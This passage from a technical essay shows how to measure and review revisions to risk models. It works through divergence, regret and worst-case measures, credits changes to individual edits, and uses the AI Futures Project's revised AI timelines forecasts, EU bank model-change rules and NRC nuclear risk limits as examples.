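How the reviewer perturbs the model also matters. In a fictitious example from Watson and Holmes, a government chooses between funding a vaccine and keeping the status quo. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more, and a very small radius is enough to make the vaccine the better choice in the worst case. When Watson and Holmes perturbed the model at random instead, the status quo remained more likely to be the best choice. The first method uses the most damaging perturbation, while the second doesn't favor harmful errors over helpful ones.

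Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, provide a justification for replacing the fixed radius with a penalty that grows with distance. In terms of losses, a version with one reference model scores each action by

highest value, over all models P, of [expected loss under P − λ × KL(P relative to the reference model)]

Here λ is a separate number that expresses how much the user trusts the reference model. With the old version as the reference and λ = 1,000, going without the precaution scores 1.46 and taking it scores 1.60 (lower is better), so the operator should go without it. With λ = 500, the scores are 2.19 and 1.60, so the operator should take it. The penalty avoids a sharp cut-off for which models count, but someone still has to choose λ.

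Recent work uses data to set the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses it by checking how often the worst-case estimate is high enough to cover the loss in further batches of data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains models to predict the radius and the reference distribution. This gave reliable coverage in controlled settings but didn't consistently improve decisions. These methods probably help most when large losses are fairly common. In the first paper's simulated tests, the best decision leaves a shortfall in about one case in 20, but under the operator's old version, 90% of 200-day batches would contain no catastrophe.

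The choice of divergence can matter more than the radius when losses have no upper limit. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, studied models in which very large losses are rare but not negligible, such as the lognormal distribution. However small the radius, a KL set around such a model contains models with an infinite expected loss. With polynomial divergence, another common type, the most extreme models in the set are lognormal distributions with slightly more spread, so the set excludes models with much more extreme losses. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) also finds that the type of set can strongly influence the worst case. Capping the loss makes the worst case finite, but its value then depends on the cap.

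### When a revision lowers the risk

Suppose a revision does the reverse of revision B, lowering the catastrophe's probability from 0.003 in the current model to 0.0005. Keeping the precaution adds 0.5 a day to the expected loss if the revision is right, while dropping it adds 2 a day if the revision is wrong.

Regret, as defined here, is calculated as if the new version were right, so it is 0.5 for this revision and 2 for revision B. A reviewer who ranks revisions by regret would therefore give less attention to the one that could remove a needed precaution. KL(new relative to old) is also lower for the reduction than for the increase, so the reviewer should also calculate both measures with the versions swapped.

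As before, the best action changes when the higher estimate is 20% likely to be right, so the operator should drop the precaution only if the lower estimate is at least 80% likely to be right. Someone who initially considers the two estimates equally likely would need about 550 days without the precaution or a catastrophe to become that confident. If the higher estimate is right, an average of 1.65 catastrophes would occur over that many days without the precaution, so near misses or records from other sites are a safer source of evidence.

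Wrongly keeping a precaution is sometimes a worse mistake than wrongly dropping it. If the precaution cost 2 instead of 1, wrongly keeping it would add 1.5 a day and wrongly dropping it would add 1. But wrongly keeping a precaution can never add more than its price, while there is no such limit on what wrongly dropping one can add.

### New and dependent failures

Some revisions add a new kind of failure. Suppose the new version includes a fire with a probability of 0.0002 and a loss of 20,000, and the operator's precaution does nothing to prevent it. The expected loss of each action rises by 4, so the best action stays the same and the regret is zero. But if a sprinkler system that costs 1 a day would prevent the loss, going without it has a regret of 3. Whenever a revision adds a failure, the reviewer should add any actions that could prevent it to the list before computing regret.

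Worst-case methods based on KL divergence would not have accounted for the fire, because any model that allows an outcome the old version ruled out has infinite divergence from the old version. A set based on Wasserstein distance can include such models, but only if the person who builds it has placed the outcome on the scale used to measure distance.

Other revisions change only how often components fail together, not how often each one fails. Suppose a catastrophe happens when two safeguards fail on the same day, and each fails on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on a given day is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Suppose a revision adds a shared cause of failure, such as a power supply that serves both. Each safeguard still fails on 2% of days, but when one fails, the other has a 15% chance of failing too. The probability that both fail becomes 0.02 × 0.15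 = 0.003.

| Question | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the first safeguard fail? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Does the second safeguard fail? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Do both fail? | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

A reviewer who asks about each safeguard separately will find no disagreement between the models, even though the probability of catastrophe has risen 7.5-fold and crossed the operator's threshold of 0.001. Even a weak connection between failures can matter, since the correlation here is only 0.13 and the KL divergence between the models' joint distributions is only 0.0038. The list of questions should therefore include combinations of failures that would cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has proposed a change to any of the components.

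Dependence between accidents has no effect on the expected loss if the losses add up. Ten sites that each have a 0.0005 chance of losing 1,000 have a total expected loss of 5, whether the accidents happen separately or all at once. Dependence matters when the combined loss is more than the sum of the individual losses, for instance if a company could survive one accident but not ten.

### Extreme losses and other decision rules

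Nobody can say exactly how large a loss such as human extinction would be, and some people would treat it as infinite. The threshold is then zero, so every effective precaution is worth taking unless a revision removes the risk completely. But nobody can afford every precaution, so a revision would still matter if it changed which precautions reduce the risk most for a given budget.

Some people reject expected loss as a guide to extreme risks because it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 1,000 trillion as equal to a certain loss of 1,000, so a speculative scenario can outweigh everything else. Others object that averaging gives disasters too little weight.

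Watson and Holmes discuss several alternatives. One is to choose the action with the least bad worst outcome, which they consider far too pessimistic for practical use. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Value at risk is the loss at a chosen percentile. The operator's best action depends heavily on the rule:

| What the operator compares | Old version | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
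| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | No precaution | No precaution | Precaution | No precaution |
| Average loss on the worst 10% of days | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution | No precaution |
| Loss at the 99th percentile | No precaution | No precaution | No precaution | No precaution |
| Worst possible loss | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution |

Only revision B matters to someone who compares average losses, and only revision C matters to someone who compares average losses on the worst 10% of days. On those days, the average loss under the old version is 7.0 without the precaution and 3.0 with it, but under C the loss without it is only 2.5. The 99th percentile does not reflect the catastrophe, because the catastrophe's probability is below 1% in every version. The worst possible loss does not depend on probability, so a revision can affect a choice based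 on it only by adding or removing an outcome.

These disagreements are about values, so better modelling won't resolve them. A reviewer can still compute the best action under more than one rule and report any revision that changes the best action under a rule the users accept.

### Typical false alarms and misses

The measures tend to fail in different ways. For catastrophes, missing an important change is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but too many false alarms will leave reviewers no time for the changes that matter.

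| Measure | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute or squared difference | A common event becomes somewhat more likely | A catastrophe's probability crosses a threshold close to zero |
| Log odds or Chan-Darwiche distance | A tiny probability changes tenfold but stays far below every threshold | A probability moves from just below a threshold to just above it |
| KL(new relative to old) | A common event becomes somewhat more likely | The new version deletes a catastrophe |
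| Wasserstein distance on the loss scale | A risk rises that no available action can reduce | A small rise crosses a threshold |
| Regret | The assumed loss is wrong and puts the threshold between the two versions | The list of actions omits a useful precaution |
| Value of finding out which version is right | The reviewer gives an implausible revision too much weight | Both versions share the same error |
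| Log-score value of information | The answer matters only at thresholds that no user has | A warning sign is very unlikely but would change the decision |
| Safety-weighted score | No real precaution has a threshold in the chosen range | The change affects frequent, smaller losses outside the range |
| Worst case within a KL radius | The radius admits implausible models with huge losses | The old version ruled out the outcome that matters |

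## Tracing a changed forecast to its causes

A revision often combines several edits, so a reviewer who finds that it changes the best action will want to know which edit is responsible. The modellers may have added data, changed parameters (the numbers they estimate or choose), altered the model's structure or corrected an error. Each kind of edit needs a different check. For example, the reviewer can trace new data to its source or ask a second expert about a parameter. A corrected error also casts doubt on the model's earlier forecasts.

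### Dividing revision B between two edits

Suppose the operator's model multiplies a hazard rate, the daily chance that something dangerous happens, by the chance that a barrier fails to contain it. In the old version these are 0.001 and 0.5. Revision B raises them to 0.004 and 0.75. The reviewer can also run the model with each edit alone:

| Hazard rate | Barrier failure | Probability of catastrophe | Regret from going without the precaution |
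| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.00075 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 2 |

The share of the 0.0025 rise attributed to the hazard rate depends on the order of the edits. Changing the rate first raises the probability from 0.0005 to 0.002, so 0.0015 is attributed to the rate and the remaining 0.001 to the barrier. Changing the barrier first raises it only to 0.00075, which leaves 0.00225 for the rate. The order matters because each edit magnifies the other's effect, and the extra increase from combining them is attributed to whichever edit comes second.

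The usual compromise is the Shapley average, which averages each edit's credit over every possible order of making the edits. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the rate gets (0.0015 + 0.00225) / 2 = 0.001875, or 75% of the rise, and the barrier gets 0.000625. The credits always add up to the whole change, and an edit that makes no difference in any order gets zero.

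The Shapley average doesn't show which edit changes the decision. Here the rate edit alone raises the forecast above the operator's threshold of 0.001 and the barrier edit alone doesn't, so the operator should take the precaution even if the barrier edit turns out to be a mistake. In the earlier example with a power surge, the forecast crosses the threshold only when both edits are made. The Shapley average would split that rise evenly between them, but rejecting either edit would reverse the decision. Reporting the whole table of combinations is better when it is short enough.

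If a model only multiplies its inputs, measuring each input's effect as a ratio gives the same result whichever input is changed first. The hazard rate has quadrupled and barrier failure has risen by half, so they multiply the probability of a catastrophe by 4 and 1.5 in either order, and together they make it six times as likely.

Sometimes one order of edits makes more sense than the others. If the barrier figure rose because someone fixed a bug, the reviewer should probably make that edit first, because the old version should have given 0.00075. The new hazard rate then accounts for the other 0.00225.

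Four kinds of edit give 16 combinations, and the reviewer already has two of them, the old version and the new one. Some of the other 14 may be impossible to run. A parameter that exists only in the new structure can't be used in the old one, so the reviewer has to treat the new parameter and the change in structure as a single edit. If the model is a simulation, the runs should share their random draws.

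### Five versions of one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has publicly revised its forecasts several times, usually with reasons. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027.

The group's headline milestone has changed twice. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be if every programmer matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. An automated coder, a somewhat lower milestone, could replace the company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher could replace its human researchers too. The group also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

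The authors publish both the model's output and their own overall judgement, which allows for things the model leaves out. These are the medians for each update's main milestone:

| Update | Milestone | Median from the model | Authors' overall judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028, from two variants | Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: 2029; Lifland: late 2030 | Kokotajlo: 2030; Lifland: mid-2032 |
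| April 2026 | Automated coder | Not given separately | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: December 2027 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027, after filtering | All authors: probably in 2027 |

### The 2025 model and titotal's critique

The scenario's date, 2027, was never the group's median. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The scenario stayed in 2027 because that was still his mode, or single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland chose a later median than the model's partly in case the model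 was wrong or missing something.

One variant of the model extended a trend in time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

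On that curve, the starting point hardly affects the most likely date for a superhuman coder. When someone cut the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain, even though it was one of the model's most influential numbers.

The group conceded some mistakes, paid titotal $500 and dropped one of its arguments for the curve. But the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer, later reply, rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the model was bad. Lifland had already released an update with medians of 2029 and 2030, which still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

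In July Lifland's overall median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group equates with TED-AI, moved from 2031 to 2033. Lifland gave two reasons, corrections to the model and new evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, but didn't say how much of the two-year delay came from each.

### The December 2025 rebuild

The group replaced the model at the end of the year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says this pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by about three to five years. The new model's headline milestone was the automated coder, but the group compared the two models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder, using Lifland's median parameters in both. The old model gave January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with ordinary exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031.

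The post divides the five-year delay among several changes. The last column sorts them into the four kinds used here:

| Change | Delay in years | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | About 0.4 | Parameters |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 | Structure and corrected errors |
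| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 | Parameters |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 | Structure |

The two-year item has two parts. The old model included an unnoticed assumption that software research doesn't get harder as progress continues. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate. The post doesn't divide the two years between these parts, but the bug must account for less than one year. If the unnoticed assumption also counts as an error, the two errors together account for between one and two years.

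New data explain only about an eighth of the delay. The forecast moved mainly because the group changed its account of how AI research works, so most of the delay doesn't reflect a slowdown in AI progress. The credits add up to five years, but the post doesn't give the order of the changes or mention averaging over orders. Some of these effects probably magnify one another, so a different order could give noticeably different credits.

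Lifland and Kokotajlo then both moved the model's dates for the automated coder later. Lifland did so mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo intuitively expected the milestone sooner than the model predicted, but added a year to the model's date anyway, partly out of caution. But for TED-AI, Lifland's median by January was about 18 months earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

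### Press reports that mixed up the statistics

Several newspapers reported the rebuild as a retreat from a 2027 prediction. The AI Futures Project's clarification lists errors in articles from the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and other outlets. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027, some compared the old mode with a new median, and others attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo when the site was showing results for Lifland's parameters.

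Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. If 2028 means the middle of the year, as the group assumes in its own charts, the delay is about two and a half years. Measured from the scenario's 2027, it is about three and a half. The median and the mode can behave very differently, as in the nanosecond test, which moved the median to 2035 while the mode stayed in 2026.

The group said the mistake was easy to make because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default. It also distinguishes the median of all the simulated dates from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. These two dates can be quite different. The December figures of January 2027 and December 2031 come from setting every parameter to its median.

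In January 2026, as in April 2025, the group thought people should prepare for AGI and superintelligence to arrive soon.

### New data in April 2026, new methods in August

By April the forecast dates had moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's previous median for the automated coder as late 2029 and Lifland's as early 2032. These are slightly earlier than the December figures, apparently because the update uses forecasts saved on 26 January for its comparison. Both medians then moved about a year and a half earlier, as did those for TED-AI.

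Kokotajlo and Lifland list four main reasons for the change. METR had revised its time-horizon series, and results were available for three new AI models. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

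Only the results for new AI models are purely new data. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which could also change the estimates for older models. To separate the effect of the revision from that of the new results, the group could have run its January model on the original series, then on the revised series for the same AI models, and then on the revised series with the three new AI models added.

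The post doesn't divide the shift among the four reasons, but a simple exponential trend gives a rough estimate of how much the lower requirement contributed. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. That is 8.7 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 6.3 months at 4, so the estimated contribution again depends on the order in which the changes are applied. The true figure is probably lower, since doublings speed up in the group's model. Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without a change to the requirement, which suggests that the reasons they shared account for most of the shift.

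In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two new ways of forecasting the automated coder. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave similar dates, and the authors' medians moved only about half a year earlier:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
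| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but allowed that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

The simplest version of the programming method has three inputs, so anyone can test it. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

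Replacing the 2 with 4, the average from a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic, gives September 2027. Replacing it with 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, gives May 2029. The disagreement about this one number shifts the forecast by 20 months, far more than the change from April to August.

Some overall judgements stayed close to the model. Kokotajlo moved its median by only a month. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

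The August post also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group's documents had previously implied the opposite, though some authors had assumed no slowdown all along. Part of any difference between the August forecasts and earlier ones may therefore come from a change in the question being forecast. Neither the April post nor the August one recommended a new course of action.

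### A result with a forecast probability below 4%

METR published a study of Anthropic's rate of progress in November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that a combined score on many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

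In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a figure that high in November below 4%.

They kept the model and its parameter distributions, and selected the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. This isolates the effect of the data, because the model's structure stays the same and the parameters change only through the selection. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. The median was later when they also required the simulations to match an estimated factor of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

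All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His August median of November 2027 was for the automated coder, so it isn't comparable with the new date.

When so few simulated futures match the evidence, the model may be wrong. The futures that do match may depend on extreme parameter values, while the real explanation is something the model leaves out. The paper considers changes to both parameters and structure that might explain the error, but it calls this analysis highly preliminary and draws no strong conclusions.

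The update also depends on METR's 80%, which is itself an attribution. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments has probably grown faster than its past trend. Tadepalli calculates that growth at twice the trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. If the effects multiply, AI would account for a factor of at most 1.9 / 1.24, or about 1.5, instead of 1.7.

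These two causes are hard to separate even in principle. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power. If AI made the researchers more productive, one could credit the extra computing power to either cause.

Tadepalli also distrusts researchers' reports of their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

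Whether a safety rule applies can depend on which cause a change is attributed to. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met only if overall progress is twice as fast as before and AI, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

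A forecast can also change because the forecaster is responding late to old evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that many people were reacting to the METR report when they should have updated months earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

This time, Lifland and colleagues called for AI companies to urgently pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In the summer, the group had already published proposals for regulating AI, so the main change was greater urgency.

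### What a reader can calculate

The published figures are enough to compare medians and, in some cases, tails. Between December and August, Lifland's median date for the automated coder moved two and a half years earlier, and the 90% date moved about 15 years earlier. The 10% date stayed in mid-2027, so anyone planning for an early arrival had little reason to change their plans.

A divergence can also be calculated for the November filtering. Keeping only the futures in an event that had probability q gives a KL divergence (new relative to old) of ln(1/q) and a total variation of 1 − q. In Kokotajlo's distribution, a factor of at least 1.7 had a probability below 0.04, so keeping only those futures would give a KL divergence above 3.2 nats, more than 60 times revision A's, and a total variation above 0.96. These figures cover everything in the simulated futures, and the divergence between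 the distributions of arrival dates alone could be much smaller. The other updates give only three percentiles, which are too few to calculate an exact divergence.

Nobody can score the arrival dates yet, but earlier predictions from the scenario have resolved. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised this figure to about 75%. In November the group calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the first covers many measures and the second covers only one.

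The group hasn't published any actions or losses, so readers who want to calculate regret or the value of information have to supply their own. Suppose a government would start preparing if the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 were at least 10%. It would prepare under Lifland's December forecast and under all three August forecasts, so the regret from replacing the December forecast with any of the August ones is zero. If the government required a 50% chance, only Kokotajlo's August forecast would justify starting.

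## Deciding which changes need review

Besides measuring changes, an institution needs a rule for which changes require approval, which require only a report, and what to do while a review is under way. Banks in the European Union have worked under such a rule for their credit-risk models since 2014.

### What banks' credit-risk models predict

A bank may, with its supervisor's permission, use its own models to work out how much capital it needs in case borrowers don't repay. The models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, the share of the debt the bank would lose in a default, and how much of any unused credit line the borrower would have drawn by then. A formula in EU law turns these estimates into a risk weight for each loan. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 50% adds €500,000 to the bank's risk-weighted total, and the bank must hold capital of at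 least 8% of that, or €40,000. If a revised model lowers the weight to 40%, the requirement falls to €32,000.

Capital is expensive, so banks have a reason to prefer revisions that lower their estimates of risk. Supervisors worry that a bank will hold too little capital.

### The 2014 rule

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), what a bank must do depends partly on how much a change lowers its risk-weighted total:

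| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
| --- | --- |
| A fall of 1.5% for the whole banking group, or of 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get approval before using it |
| A fall of 5% or more for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months before using it |
| A smaller fall, or any increase | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

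The bank applies both versions to the same loans on the same date, so growth in its lending doesn't count as a change to the model. Suppose a bank has a risk-weighted total of €100 billion, of which its mortgage model accounts for €8 billion. A revision that lowers the €8 billion to €7 billion cuts the model's figure by 12.5% and the group's by 1%, so it needs only advance notice. A revision that lowers the €8 billion to €6.7 billion cuts the model's figure by just over 16%, so it needs approval.

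Some kinds of change need approval whatever their size. These include any change to the definition of default, a new approach to sorting borrowers into risk grades, and a change in the fundamental method for estimating defaults or losses. Changing the data sources or moving the risk control unit within the organisation requires advance notice. If a bank is unsure which category applies, it must choose the stricter one.

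The size limits apply only to decreases in a single output, the amount of capital. If they were applied instead to the operator's expected loss without the precaution, only revision C would need approval, because C lowers that loss by 41% while A and B raise it. Exempting B makes sense even though it is the revision that changes the best action, because B calls for more caution and a long approval process would delay telling the operator. Waiting 30 days to take the precaution adds 60 to the expected loss if B is right, whereas taking it for those 30 days adds only 15 if the old version is right.

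### The 2026 draft

On 30 March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, published a final draft that would replace most of the 2014 tests. According to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), too many changes had needed approval. Applications left supervisors little time to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. Some approvals took several years, during which banks kept using models with known faults.

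The main cause seems to have been the list of kinds of change that needed approval whatever their size. The EBA estimated that about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would not have counted as material under the size limits alone. It considered a reduction that large unwarranted, so it kept a shorter list. It did not estimate how much the shorter list would reduce the number of material changes, and it warned that its sample might not represent future changes because it came partly from a period when banks were repairing their models.

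The draft keeps the limits of 1.5%, 15% and 5% for changes to a model. The kinds that would still need approval whatever their size are:

- **Redesigns.** Examples are replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, or fitting the model to outside credit ratings instead of the bank's own record of defaults. A change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers, or how it spreads them across grades, also counts.
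- **New ways of setting the numbers.** One example is switching from calibrating each risk grade separately to calibrating the whole portfolio at once.
- **Major changes to the definition of default.** The bank counts every borrower whose status changes, in either direction, and divides by the number of defaults before the change.

The last of these is a flip rate, and it shows changes that a net figure would miss. If there were 1,000 defaults before and a new definition adds 60 and removes 50, the net change is 1%, but the ratio is 11% because it counts additions and removals together. Each bank sets its own limit for this ratio. Some banks asked for a common limit, but the EBA thought their portfolios differed too much.

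Most other changes on the old list, such as adding a risk factor or recalibrating after cleaning the data, would need only advance notice unless they exceeded a size limit.

The EBA also considered requiring approval only when a change was both large and of a listed kind. It rejected this because a change that wasn't on the list could then greatly reduce a bank's capital without approval. Size limits alone could have missed a redesigned model that gives nearly the same total as the old one today but a very different one in a recession. Similarly, a revised world model may give nearly the same results as the old one except in rare events. Lower size limits were another option, but the EBA expected them to catch mostly changes that didn't deserve a review.

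A bank that extends a model to new loans needs approval if those loans add 15% or more to the risk-weighted total the model covers, or if the bank can't show that the model's data represent the new loans. A world model should get a similar check when someone starts using it in a new region, even if nobody has edited it.

The draft does not appear to be law yet. The EBA sent it to the European Commission on the day of publication, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). KPMG's *IRB model changes* explains that the new criteria will apply only after the EU adopts them and publishes them in its Official Journal. In July 2026, the 2014 regulation was still in force and had not been amended since 2015.

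### Using a revision before the review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, decided to change its own procedure without waiting for the new criteria. It carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, more than 90% of them in response to banks' requests for new approvals or material changes. In March the ECB (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 it would let a bank use a materially changed credit-risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. One of the bank's internal control functions must first confirm that the model complies with the rules and is ready to use.

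If the new model lowers risk weights, they can't fall below 98% of their current level until the ECB has investigated on site. The bank that wanted to lower €8 billion to €6.7 billion would have to count €7.84 billion until then. When a bank extends a model to new loans, the floor is 100%. The ECB can still require an investigation first in what it calls sensitive cases, though KPMG points out that this term has no clear definition.

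An operator can reduce the loss from waiting for review by using a revised model's forecasts at once but keeping any current precaution until someone has checked them. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, so the operator is taking a precaution that revision C would end. Keeping the precaution through a 30-day review would add 15 to the expected loss if C is right, while dropping it immediately would add 120 if C is wrong.

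### The rule for trading models

Banks also use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading positions. A separate rule for these took effect on 3 November 2025, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025). It has limits for increases as well as decreases, though the limits for increases are looser:

| Effect of the change | Approval | Notice with extra documents |
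| --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk figure rises | 15% or more | 10% to 15% |
| Total risk figure falls | 10% or more | 5% to 10% |
| One component rises | 20% or more | 15% to 20% |
| One component falls | 15% or more | 10% to 15% |

These figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2025). The components cover losses on very bad trading days, risks with too little price data to model normally, and defaults. The limits apply only if at least one important component changes by 1% or more on the first day of testing. As with credit models, some kinds of change need approval whatever their size. All other changes need four weeks' notice, except minor corrections and upkeep within methods the supervisor has already approved.

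Trading positions change daily, so a single day's comparison could mislead. The bank normally runs the model with and without the change on 15 consecutive business days and uses the largest effect. Because the days must represent normal trading, this comparison could miss a change that matters only for unusual positions.

All three of the operator's revisions would need approval under these limits, since A raises the expected loss without the precaution by 27% and B raises it by 227%. Reviewing upward revisions helps catch mistakes, because an error can push an estimate up or down. But harmless revisions like A then take up reviewers' time, and urgent ones like B may have to wait.

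The two rules also differ on changes that a supervisor requests. Such a change to a trading model doesn't count as material. The EBA refused to make that exception for credit models, on the grounds that materiality depends on the change, not on who asked for it. The EBA has the better argument, since a bank can make mistakes while carrying out a request.

### Nuclear plants and the models of them

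Nuclear regulators use absolute limits instead of percentages. An American reactor owner who wants to change the plant in a way that affects its licence, such as testing a pump less often, can use a probabilistic model of the plant to show that the added risk is small. Regulatory Guide 1.174, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives limits for damage to the reactor core and for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away.

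| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Very small, and usually eligible whatever the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Eligible if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early release |
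| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Not normally eligible |

A 10% increase is therefore very small at a plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in a million, but not at a plant where it is 50 in a million. The NRC doesn't treat the boundaries as exact. It also considers safety margins and whether the plant would still have several independent layers of protection.

These limits apply to changes in the plant, not changes in the model. Suppose the less frequent pump tests raise the core damage frequency by 0.8 in a million, which counts as very small. Engineers later correct the pump's failure rate in the model, and their estimate of the plant's total frequency rises from 30 to 50 in a million. That increase of 20 in a million is twice the largest the NRC would normally consider, but the limit doesn't apply because only the estimate has changed. The correction could still matter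 for the earlier decision. If the corrected model puts the effect of the less frequent tests at 1.5 in a million, the increase no longer counts as very small.

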